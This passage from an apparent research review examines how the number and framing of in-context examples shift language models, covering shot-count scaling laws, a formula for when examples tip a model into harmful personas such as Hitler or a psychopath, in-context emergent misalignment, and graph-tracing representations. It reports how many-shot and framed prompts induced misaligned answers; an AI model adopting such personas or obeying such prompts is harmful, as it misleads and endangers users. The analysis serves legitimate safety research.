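The data came from 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion or 13 billion weights and context windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Montgomery and colleagues tested them on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English, with up to 511 examples in the prompt. They then refitted the formula using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict the scores on longer prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common sense and 0.006 for translation.

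These are real forecasts with small errors, but the task was probably not very hard. Montgomery and colleagues report that the benefit of further examples levels off quickly, so the curve must be nearly flat over much of the held-out region. A forecast of no change after 10,000 tokens might have been almost as accurate, and comparing the formula with that forecast would show how much the formula adds. Predicting a behavior that is still rare but rising at 10,000 tokens would be a much harder test of the method.

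Montgomery and colleagues also tested the formula, without refitting it, on five models that were not used in the fit. Few shot-count laws have been tested this way. For Llama 2 70B, the scores were within about 0.03 of the predictions on all three tasks. For models from other developers, the errors were typically around 0.06, but Gemma 2 2B scored 0.26 higher than predicted on common-sense questions. Each model was tested only on prompts at the limit of its context window, so the results show how well the formula predicts the score at one prompt length, but little about how well it predicts the change in score as examples are added.

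Montgomery and colleagues warn that their assumptions may fail for prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. The formula also leaves out the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It describes accuracy, which developers want to raise, but the behavior that a context changes may be one they have trained the model to suppress.

### Curves that turn down

In real models, adding examples can reduce the probability of the behavior they demonstrate, but none of the four laws that Arora and colleagues compared allows this. The signs of the constants rule it out in the three loss formulas. The Bayesian law rules it out because each example moves weight toward tasks that fit the examples better.

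Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, put increasing numbers of solved mathematics problems into prompts for four models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. The accuracy of all four rose and then declined. They also tested up to 1,300 examples on two Qwen 2.5 models that accept a million tokens, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. The accuracy of both dropped sharply past about 900 examples. A law fitted to the first few hundred examples would not have predicted this drop. Hu and colleagues suggest that so many examples may exceed what attention can handle or interfere with one another, but they did not look inside the models to check.

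Part of such a decline may depend on how close the prompt comes to the end of the context window. Montgomery and colleagues gave their Llama models a standard test of finding information planted in a long text. On a 16,000-token prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 with a 16,000-token window and 0.62 with a 32,000-token window. A forecaster therefore needs to know the window size as well as the number of examples, and the curve may stop holding before the prompt reaches the length the developer advertises.

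The effect of a longer prompt also depends on the task. *AdapShot* (2026) cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that models can handle 64,000 tokens when they only need to find examples similar to the question, but that some get worse at 16,000 when the task requires all the examples together. Picking up a persona from many answers may be closer to the second kind of task, but neither study tested personas.

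More flexible formulas can describe a curve that changes direction. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that adds a rising power law to a falling one, alongside several other terms. Every plot in the paper includes points held back from the fit, a stricter standard than most work on shot counts meets, and the formula extrapolates better than its competitors. The paper applies it to quantities such as model size, training data and learning rate.

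The effect of adding examples is hard to predict because the second term can be undetectable until it dominates. Adding 0.0005n to loss A changes the probability after 16 examples from 0.267 to 0.265, a difference that no practical test would detect. With the added term, the probability peaks at 0.57 after about 320 examples and then falls to 0.11 at 4,096, where A gives 0.87 and B gives 0.58. Even a formula that can express a downturn needs data from near the downturn to predict where it will occur.

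A downturn in the curve is not reassuring about safety unless its cause is known. The probability of a harmful answer might fall because the model returns to its trained behavior or because all of its answers get worse, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

### What the count leaves out

Every law so far treats prompts with the same number of examples as equivalent, apart from their length. Experiments on newer models show that this leaves out a lot. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 examples, and for reasoning tasks each example included a worked solution. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering.

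On classification tasks, the ordinary models improved steadily with more examples. On mathematics and detective stories, their accuracy was unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, could lose accuracy in mathematics as examples were added. The reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on the same kind of problem. Qwen3 14B went from 66% correct on geometry with 16 examples to 73% with 128. When Chung and colleagues switched off its intermediate reasoning but kept the same weights and prompt, it scored 66%, a drop about as large as the gain from the 112 extra examples.

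The order of the examples also mattered. Chung and colleagues shuffled each set five times and measured how much the accuracy varied. On classification tasks the variation was low, in line with earlier studies in which order mattered less as prompts grew. On reasoning tasks it increased with the number of examples. Average accuracy over random orders can still follow a smooth curve, but on reasoning tasks that curve predicts less accurately, as prompts get longer, how the model will do with the one order a user or attacker supplies.

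Choosing examples that resembled the question helped on a classification task about banking queries, but on the reasoning tasks it gave worse results than choosing the least similar examples or not selecting at all. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that problems with similar wording can require different methods. If they are right, the value of an example depends on the question that follows it, so K in the Bayesian law cannot be a fixed property of a model and a task.

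A curve fitted to one version of a model may also not fit another version. Montgomery and colleagues found that at a fixed prompt length, Llama models with longer context windows did slightly worse on two of three tasks. They attributed this to the English books used for the extra training. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) reports that long-window versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 also score below the short-window versions, with and without examples, but proposes a different cause. It hypothesizes that a model stores less knowledge in its weights if the training context already supplies it.

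To test this, they trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights from scratch on the same books, changing only the length of the training window. Scores on general benchmarks peaked at windows of about 2,000 tokens and declined at longer ones. Since the data did not change, the choice of books cannot explain the decline.

In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were relevant to the subject. The training context changed how strongly a prompt could influence the model. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer, but they did worse without any documents and were misled more by documents that supported a wrong answer.

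In small models trained on artificial tasks, seeing more examples per prompt in training had different effects on different tasks. With simple operations on bits and strings, it made models rely more on the examples in a prompt, and consistently wrong examples misled them more. With arithmetic modulo 10, it made no difference. Developers who extend a model's window should therefore measure again how its behavior changes with the number of examples, and they cannot use a result on one task to predict the result on another.

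Researchers can predict part of a curve without fitting it to the model. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses examples that each pair an input number with the noisy numerical output of an unknown function. The experimenters drew the functions from a known distribution, so they could calculate two reference curves in advance. One is the error of a statistical method that uses the true distribution, which should be close to the lowest possible error. The other is the expected error of a rule that copies the output of the nearest earlier input.

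Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights received between 0 and 49 examples. Their errors generally approached the lower reference and stayed well below the upper one. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ noticeably from each other. For rapidly varying functions, the models' errors fell below the lower reference after a few examples, so it is not a strict bound in practice. The references give an approximate range for the error curve rather than its exact path, but they required no measurements of the models.

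Akata and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight model on smooth functions, which its predictions had matched poorly. Its errors moved toward the lower reference at every number of examples, and its predictions became more typical of smooth functions. In this setting, as in Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments, further training changed the tendencies the model had before it was given any examples. As with the coins and urns, the calculation was possible only because the experimenters chose the distribution.

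## Predicting when examples tip a model into another persona

A shot-count curve describes only how the number of examples changes a model's behavior. Bigelow and colleagues also study activation steering, and they describe both effects with a single formula for persona prompts. With the right constants, a developer could solve the formula for the transition point and learn, for example, how many answers in the voice of a psychopath would make a model more likely than not to answer like one.

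### The belief dynamics model

Let N be the number of examples in the prompt and m the strength of the steering. The model is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

It equates the odds of the persona with the odds of the answer the persona would give. The constant b is the prior log-odds, before any examples or steering. If b is −5, the model starts out giving the persona's answer 0.7% of the time.

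The term γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability for each answer that contradicts it. Every answer in the prompt fits the persona, so only the alternative loses log-probability, and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier fits had found a power law, in which the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α). Summing these contributions from 1 to N gives roughly a constant times N^(1−α), and γ is that constant. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the first example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the tenth adds 0.18 and the 27th adds 0.13.

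The sum therefore follows from Bayes' rule, but the exponent is fitted to data. Independent examples of one fixed persona should carry the same weight on average, but later ones count for less, and the theory doesn't explain why.

The term a·m is the effect of steering. Bigelow and colleagues build a steering vector by averaging a model's activations over texts that show the persona's answer and subtracting the average over texts that show the opposite answer. They then add m times this vector to the activations at one layer. If the model represents the persona along a direction d, and later layers compute the persona's log-odds as a weighted sum of the activations, then adding m·d changes the log-odds by the same amount in every prompt. The constant a converts the steering strength m into log-odds. They fit a to the model's behavior because their vector only approximates d.

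They interpret steering as a change in the prior. The behavior alone can't confirm this, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would also add a constant to the log-odds.

### Solving for the transition point

At the transition point the log-odds are zero:

a·m + b + γN^(1−α) = 0.

Moving the first two terms to the other side and dividing by γ gives N^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)/γ. Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives

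N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If b = −5 and γ = 0.5, the bracketed term is 10 without steering, and N* then depends only on α. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds reduces the term to 8, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 12.

| α | N* without steering | N* with a·m = +1 | N* with a·m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 64 | 144 |

If γ is positive and α is below 1, N* is finite, so according to the formula, enough examples can overcome any prior. As more are added, the probability of the persona approaches 100%. The formula has no constant that caps this probability at a lower level, so it cannot show that a model is safe at every context length.

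Small errors in α matter because α is in the exponent. If the true value is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.32, the predicted transition moves from 27 to 30 examples. The same error at a true value of 0.50 moves it from 100 to 121.

An error in α is harder to notice in a real fit because the other constants partly compensate for it. Suppose the true constants are b = −5, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, and an experimenter has tested up to eight examples. Over that range, a curve with b = −5, γ = 0.758 and α = 0.5 stays within little more than half a percentage point of the true one, and both reach about 5% at eight examples. But the true transition comes at 27 examples, while the second curve predicts it at 44. A developer who relied on the second curve and capped prompts at 35 examples would have allowed the shift.

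### Tests on five personas

Besides the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic characters, Bigelow and colleagues tested a moral nihilist and a character who believes that life has no meaning. For each model and persona, they measured behavior at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. At each length they drew 100 random sets of examples, and repeated the measurements at different steering strengths. The fit used 29 strengths, so they estimated four constants from 725 averages. For each test they held out about three neighboring strengths.

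| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with transition points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also fit Llama 3.1 70B (0.98) and the task with swapped sentiment labels (0.96). The fit was weaker for traits that models readily show without examples, such as an interest in science (0.87).

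Four constants reproduce hundreds of measurements, so the shape of the formula is probably about right for these prompts. The correlations are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast when a transition will happen, because they would still be perfect if every predicted transition came at twice the true number of examples. Many of the measured probabilities are also close to 0 or 1, which are easy to predict.

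The held-out data were close to the data used in the fit. Near zero, the steering strengths were 0.1 apart, so with three held out, the remaining strengths on either side could be only 0.4 apart. Every fit also included prompts of all lengths up to 128 examples, so Bigelow and colleagues never predicted behavior at 128 examples from behavior at 16. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more, so constants from a small model would have predicted the transition too late in the 70B model.

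The constants also describe averages over 100 prompts. An average of 50% could mean that every prompt gives 50%, or that half give 10% and half give 90%. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with findings in cognitive science that groups of people can behave optimally even when individuals don't. The average matters less to a developer worried about an attacker, because the attacker needs only one prompt with an early transition.

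### What steering could add to a forecast

Steering is the only part of the formula that requires access to a model's internals, and it could be used for a test that the experiments did not include. Steering toward the persona reduces the number of examples needed for the transition. With the constants above and α = 0.3, adding 1, 2 or 3 to the log-odds moves the transition to about 20, 13 or 7 examples. An experimenter could measure these earlier transitions in short prompts, then calculate where the transition lies without steering before running any prompt that long. If the calculation worked, access to the internals would have made possible a forecast that could not be made from the unsteered curve.

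The method would work only where steering has a regular effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula matched the model's response at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the three hostile personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, the value for random answers, even in long prompts. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. In some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that those models may represent the persona nonlinearly or not at all, or that the steering vectors were poor.

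Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for a belief about a persona inside a language model, using statements from the same collection of personas. They first computed an average vector for each of three personas from a separate set of statements. Then they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one character, followed by "Another statement about myself:", and recorded the activations at that point. They expressed each activation as a mixture of the three vectors, with coefficients that add up to one.

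Without any statements, each persona had a coefficient of about a third. After 128 statements, the correct persona's coefficient was 0.95. In small transformers trained on dice rolls and Markov chains, such coefficients closely matched the exact Bayesian probabilities, and replacing them moved the model's predictions toward the calculated ones. The personas have no exact probabilities to compare with, and Yan and colleagues describe the persona result as qualitative evidence.

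The mixture also compares the three personas only with one another. A rising coefficient means the activations increasingly resemble those for one character's statements, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to stop answering as the ordinary assistant, which is what b and N* are about. Yan and colleagues did not steer along these vectors in a language model, so we don't know whether the coefficients affect its answers.

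### Six facts about Hitler

Bigelow and colleagues used examples that display the attitudes they are meant to induce. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, early 2026) uses examples that contain no attitudes. Its prompts consist of questions and first-person answers with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler that do not individually identify him, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border or his taste in music.

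They then asked Llama 3.3 70B for its name, its parents' names, and its place and year of birth, collecting 100 answers for each number of facts. With about six facts, half of the answers matched Hitler, and with 15, nearly all did. The belief dynamics model fit the curve well. Answers to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, also changed. Their average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, and with 32 facts it was between 20 and 30. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

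Qwen3-Next 80B needed more of the same facts than Llama, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. GPT-4.1 leveled off at about 90% Hitler answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. A formula that always approaches 100% cannot describe that plateau. Yet GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama to the killer robot persona from *The Terminator*. GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. A single susceptibility number for each model therefore could not predict the results for both personas.

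Three other datasets, which contained names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. In earlier work, fine-tuning on the same datasets had changed models' behavior well beyond those subjects. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out a persona only if the training text contained a coherent character who fits the examples. This explanation fits the results, but they had no measure of how well the training text covered a character, so they could not have used the explanation to predict which datasets would fail.

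*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) repeated the procedure on the same Llama model with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. The table shows the average share of answers that embodied the character.

| Facts in the prompt | Answers in character |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 32 | 50% |

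At six facts, this average is far below the 50% for Hitler. It passes 50% at about 32 facts, but that threshold fits few of the characters. Famous ones reached 80–100%, and obscure ones stayed at zero. Part of this gap may come from the questions, since five of the 15 characters were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with no well-known name or birthplace to give.

### Evidence against a persona

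If context works by adding evidence, ordinary assistant answers should count against a persona. Berczi and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on the Hitler facts. They filled the prompt with ordinary answers, such as an explanation that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five.

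The two results are compatible with Berczi and colleagues' additive model, in which the log-odds of a persona are the original prior plus shifts from fine-tuning and from the context. Before the assistant answers were added, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two rounds (log-odds of 0.9) and 99% after five (log-odds of 4.6). If the assistant answers subtracted 3 from both log-odds, the 71% would fall to 11%, but the 99% would fall only to 83%.

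One result doesn't fit the sum. When the model had been fine-tuned for only one or two rounds, the first four to eight assistant answers made it more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and cued the fine-tuned behavior before the content of the answers had much effect. If so, an example's form and content both act as evidence, and they can point in opposite directions.

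### How much of it is role-play

A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment found that Llama sometimes commented on the prompt, in one case remarking that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that inducing a persona through context is "largely role-play". They think the model recognizes that the user wants it to adopt a character and works out which one. They add that it still takes on the character's behavior, and that their early experiments suggest fine-tuning changes the model more deeply.

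Sturgeon and colleagues found support for the role-play reading in the model's activations. They applied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones to claims that are false today but that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one such claim is that an invisible aether carries light waves. With 32 facts about the character in the prompt, the scores of these claims fell less than those of other false claims, but they did not move toward the scores of true statements. The gap between the two kinds of false claim was 0.88 on the probe's scale. Facts about a mixture of other characters produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts one of about 0.35, so most of the change did not depend on which person the prompt described.

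The distinction doesn't make the behavior safe, because an answer given in a role can still do harm, but it does change what someone has to predict. If the model is inferring what the user wants, the important evidence is whatever makes the prompt look like a request to play a character. Six facts might be enough in a prompt that looks like a guessing game and far too few in one that looks like research notes.

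### The same harmful text in different frames

Experiments with bad advice test this possibility more directly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, but Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can also cause it, without changing the weights. According to Liu and colleagues, that work attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and finds that the effect grows when instructions prioritize the context.

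In August 2026, Liu and colleagues examined which features of the context matter. They presented eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents, then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. With ten sets of financial advice, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time when the advice appeared as earlier answers and 0.6% of the time when it appeared as excerpts. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

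The documents left out the users' original questions, so the two prompts differed in more than their labels. To separate the possible causes, Liu and colleagues presented the same financial advice to Gemini in several ways.

| How the prompt presents the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Assistant demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
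| Log of earlier assistant answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The model misbehaved when the prompt presented the harmful advice as behavior to continue. Neither the harmful text nor the question-and-answer format was enough to cause this. The instruction to continue did not cause misaligned answers by itself, since Gemini gave none when the documents contained safe advice. Two attacks that had succeeded 40–56% of the time failed in every trial when a system message marked the material as untrusted evidence.

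The source of the financial advice mattered much more for xAI's Grok 4.1 than for Gemini. With the instruction to continue, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the advice appeared as its own earlier answers, and 1.0% when it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no misalignment from either demonstrations or documents.

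Liu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside GPT-OSS 20B and found a direction in its activations that responded to the combination of harmful advice and an instruction to continue. Steering against this direction reduced misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but steering along random directions gave rates from 6% to 22%. Steering toward the direction also lowered the rate, to 9.4%. The direction therefore tracks the condition that produces the behavior but does not predictably control the behavior, so it cannot provide a useful value of a.

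### Is the number of examples the right variable?

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. With financial advice, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero without examples to 40.6% after two, then fell to 39.7% after eight, 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64 as refusals became more common. The belief dynamics model can't produce this curve with any constants, because γN^(1−α) either always rises or always falls as N grows. The experiment used only one set of advice, so the decline might be due to the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

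The number of examples, N, worked well as a measure of evidence for Bigelow and colleagues because they drew the examples at random from one dataset and presented them in one format. N can replace the evidence term in their general equation, log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)], only when the examples are interchangeable.

Biographical facts differ in how strongly they point to a particular character. A fact true of half of all people doubles the odds of that character, while a fact true of one person in a thousand multiplies them by a thousand. Ten of the common facts, if they are independent, raise the odds about as much as one of the rare ones. Facts about birds may not raise the odds at all, however many there are, because they don't favor any character over the assistant.

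The general equation can also account for framing. An assistant's earlier answers are evidence about how that assistant behaves, but a quotation from a stranger isn't, so moving the same text from demonstrations to documents would bring γ close to zero and N* close to infinity. However, the text itself doesn't determine γ. Gemini and Grok gave tool outputs very different weights, and nobody has derived those weights from the models' internals. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would explain their results equally well, without any inference about personas.

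The total evidence in the examples might predict the transition better than their number, N. An experimenter could measure how much more probable each example becomes when the system prompt assigns the model the persona, then add up the logarithms of these ratios. None of these studies tests whether the sum predicts the transition. It would be useful if it let experimenters forecast the effect of hundreds of examples from measurements on single ones. But the fitted formula suggests that simple addition would overestimate the effect, since Bigelow and colleagues needed the exponent α to make later examples count for less.

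## Sudden reorganization of internal representations as context grows

In the persona experiments, a transition point shows up only in the model's answers, but an earlier change in the activations could give warning of it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such a change in Llama 3.1 8B, in a task where the prompt gives familiar words a new arrangement.

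### Words on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues place ordinary words on a grid at random. A small version might look like this:

```
apple   bird    car
egg     house   milk
plane   opera   box
```

A random walk starts at one word and moves at each step to a neighbor above, below, left or right. The model receives only the resulting list, such as "apple bird house milk box opera house egg", and has to predict the next word. The valid next words after "egg" are its neighbors "apple", "house" and "plane". Accuracy in this graph-tracing task is the total probability the model gives to valid next words, so probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for these three would give an accuracy of 0.7.

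The main experiments use a 4 × 4 grid of words, a ring of ten and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, the prompt lists random pairs of neighboring words instead of a walk.

Park and colleagues look for the arrangement inside the model by averaging each word's activations over roughly the last 50 tokens into one vector. They plot these vectors along their first two principal components, the two directions in which they differ most. As the context grows, the plot increasingly resembles the grid, somewhat stretched in the middle, where the walk goes most often. When the words are arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" are close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings suggest, but on opposite sides in a late one.

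### Dirichlet energy

A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measure how well the activations match the graph. Their measure is the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors on the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all i and j, so it counts each edge twice. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations.

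Suppose three words form a path, apple – bird – car, and each word's activation is a single number. If apple is at 0, bird at 2 and car at 1, the squared distances along the two edges are 4 and 1, so E = 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. Swapping the activations of bird and car puts the words in path order and lowers E to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The normalized energy divides E by the same sum over all pairs of words, not just neighbors.

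| Arrangement | Apple | Bird | Car | Energy | Normalized energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of order | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.83 |
| In path order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| In path order, half the size | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All at one point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Low energy alone is weak evidence, because shrinking all the activations lowers the energy and giving every word the same activation makes it zero. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with standardized activations, which rules out both explanations, and got similar but noisier results.

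The paper also proves that if the activations have the lowest possible energy without collapsing, their first two principal components give a standard layout of the graph. In the model, the components matched this layout closely for the grid (cosine similarity of about 0.95) and less well for the honeycomb (about 0.75).

### Energy falls before accuracy climbs

The energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb quickly. Park and colleagues found the same order in other Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To locate the transition, they plotted accuracy against context length on a logarithmic axis, fit one straight line to the slow initial rise and another to the faster rise that follows, and took the point where the lines meet.

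Could the model simply be copying? A perfect copier needs to have met the current word once before, and can then repeat whatever followed it. If the prompt draws n words at random, the probability that a given word is among the first l is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

With 25 words, this is 64% after 25 tokens and 98% after 100. The model's curve matched neither this curve nor the one for a version that requires two earlier occurrences. This mismatch rules out a perfect copier, but not one that becomes more confident with each repetition.

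On larger grids the transition comes later, and its position follows a power law in the grid's side length. This result comes closest to a forecast, since someone who knew the transition points for small grids could calculate the one for a larger grid. But Park and colleagues fitted the power law to points they had already measured and didn't test it on a held-out grid.

They suggest that percolation theory might explain the transition. In bond percolation, connections appear at random between isolated points. They form only small clusters at first, but past a threshold one cluster contains a sizable share of all the points. That share grows continuously from zero, but its slope changes abruptly at the threshold. The model might similarly collect edges from the prompt until they connect most of the words. The energy calculation gives a reason to expect this, because while the known edges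 form separate clusters, the lowest-energy arrangements place each cluster at a single point, so the layout within a cluster isn't visible in a plot.

Park and colleagues call the analogy with percolation loose. Small graphs blur the threshold, and the team estimates that a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100. The grid task also differs from percolation because each step of a walk starts where the last one ended, so the edges in the prompt always form one connected cluster. Separate clusters could exist only if the model had not encoded some of those edges. The ring task, which uses random pairs, is closer to the theory.

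### When the words already have an order

Language models tend to represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a shuffled order on a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbors from it. At first the model predicted days by the calendar, but those predictions soon became less likely, and with enough examples the model followed the new ring.

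The model's behavior switched while the largest differences among its activations still followed the calendar. The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, which were also the only components where the energy measured against it fell. Someone who watched only the first two components would have missed the shift. This is the case most like a prompt that works against a trained habit.

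### Is the change sudden?

Park and colleagues write in one caption that the model "continuously develops" its representation of the task, but captions in the appendix describe an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance. The measurements support only the first description. Accuracy is a sum of probabilities, so it can rise by any small amount, and the transition is a change of slope on a logarithmic axis.

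A curve with no special point can produce the same appearance. Suppose accuracy rises smoothly from 20% toward 90% with the number of tokens n:

accuracy = 0.2 + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−n/300)).

| Tokens | Accuracy | Gain per token since the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.9% | |
| 16 | 23.6% | 0.23 |
| 64 | 33.4% | 0.20 |
| 256 | 60.2% | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 87.7% | 0.04 |

Accuracy rises fastest, per token, at the beginning. But these rows are equally far apart on a logarithmic axis, so the curve looks almost flat up to 16 tokens and steep after 64. Fitting two straight lines would give a transition between the flat and steep parts, but it would only reflect the constant of 300 tokens in the formula. Such a constant could still follow a power law in grid size and be useful for forecasting, but it wouldn't show that anything inside the model had changed suddenly.

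Averaging can instead hide sharp jumps, because jumps at different points in different walks add up to a smooth curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids, but it also sums probabilities, averages over 200 trials and uses a logarithmic axis. Curves for single walks on a linear axis would be more informative. Testing much larger graphs would also help, because a true percolation threshold should become sharper as the graph grows.

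### Copying could produce the same map

In a random walk on the grid, each word is followed by one of its neighbors. An induction circuit, which repeats earlier pairs, therefore gives valid answers without any map of the grid. Arditi (2026) tested this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* by switching off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on the 4 × 4 grid.

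| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

The grid shape in the activations remained without the induction heads but broke down without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that a previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbor, so over many visits each word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbors.

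The three-word path shows how far such mixing can go. Start with unrelated vectors a, b and c for apple, bird and car, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. Then add to each the average of its neighbors:

apple = a + b

bird = b + (a + c)/2

car = c + b.

Bird is now exactly halfway between apple and car. The normalized energy has dropped from 0.67 to 0.33, the value for three words in path order, although the mixing involves no inference about a path. Arditi applied the same mixing to 16 random vectors and got a clear 4 × 4 grid. But mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens, since previous-token heads are active from the start of a prompt. Arditi leaves this question open.

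The map has some influence on the model's answers, which mixing alone would not explain, although the answers depend mostly on copying. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed from the activations a three-dimensional subspace that held the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 copying heads cut accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well cut it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Park and colleagues had also shifted a word's activation along three principal components to the position of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift.

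In Ransome's results, when the same words were in new positions, the subspace hardly overlapped with the old one. Directions found with one arrangement would therefore be of little use for reading the map in another.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder version of the task. Each position on a hidden 4 × 4 grid has four words with related meanings, and each visit to a position adds one of its words to the prompt at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of neighboring words out of the prompt, then tested Gemma 2 27B on them. The model still favored these neighbors over words from elsewhere on the grid, though less strongly than neighbors whose pairing had appeared in the prompt.

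A circuit that copies only exact pairs cannot do this, but one that matches similar words might. If "dog" and "cat" share a position and "spoon" has followed "dog", a head that treats "cat" as a match for "dog" would also predict "spoon" after "cat". So the result rules out the simplest form of copying, but it doesn't prove that the model has inferred a grid.

### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tests the two explanations against each other with prompts that mix 100-token segments of walks on a 4 × 4 grid and a 16-word ring. In one version both graphs used the same words, so each word had one set of neighbors on the grid and another on the ring. When the prompt contained equal shares of both, plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations showed the two graphs in separate, perpendicular subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying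 would have produced a single blend, but this isn't certain because they didn't simulate neighbor mixing on such prompts. Their energy measurements don't settle the question either, because the ring's normalized energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring became visible in the plots, and lower values are supposed to mean a better match.

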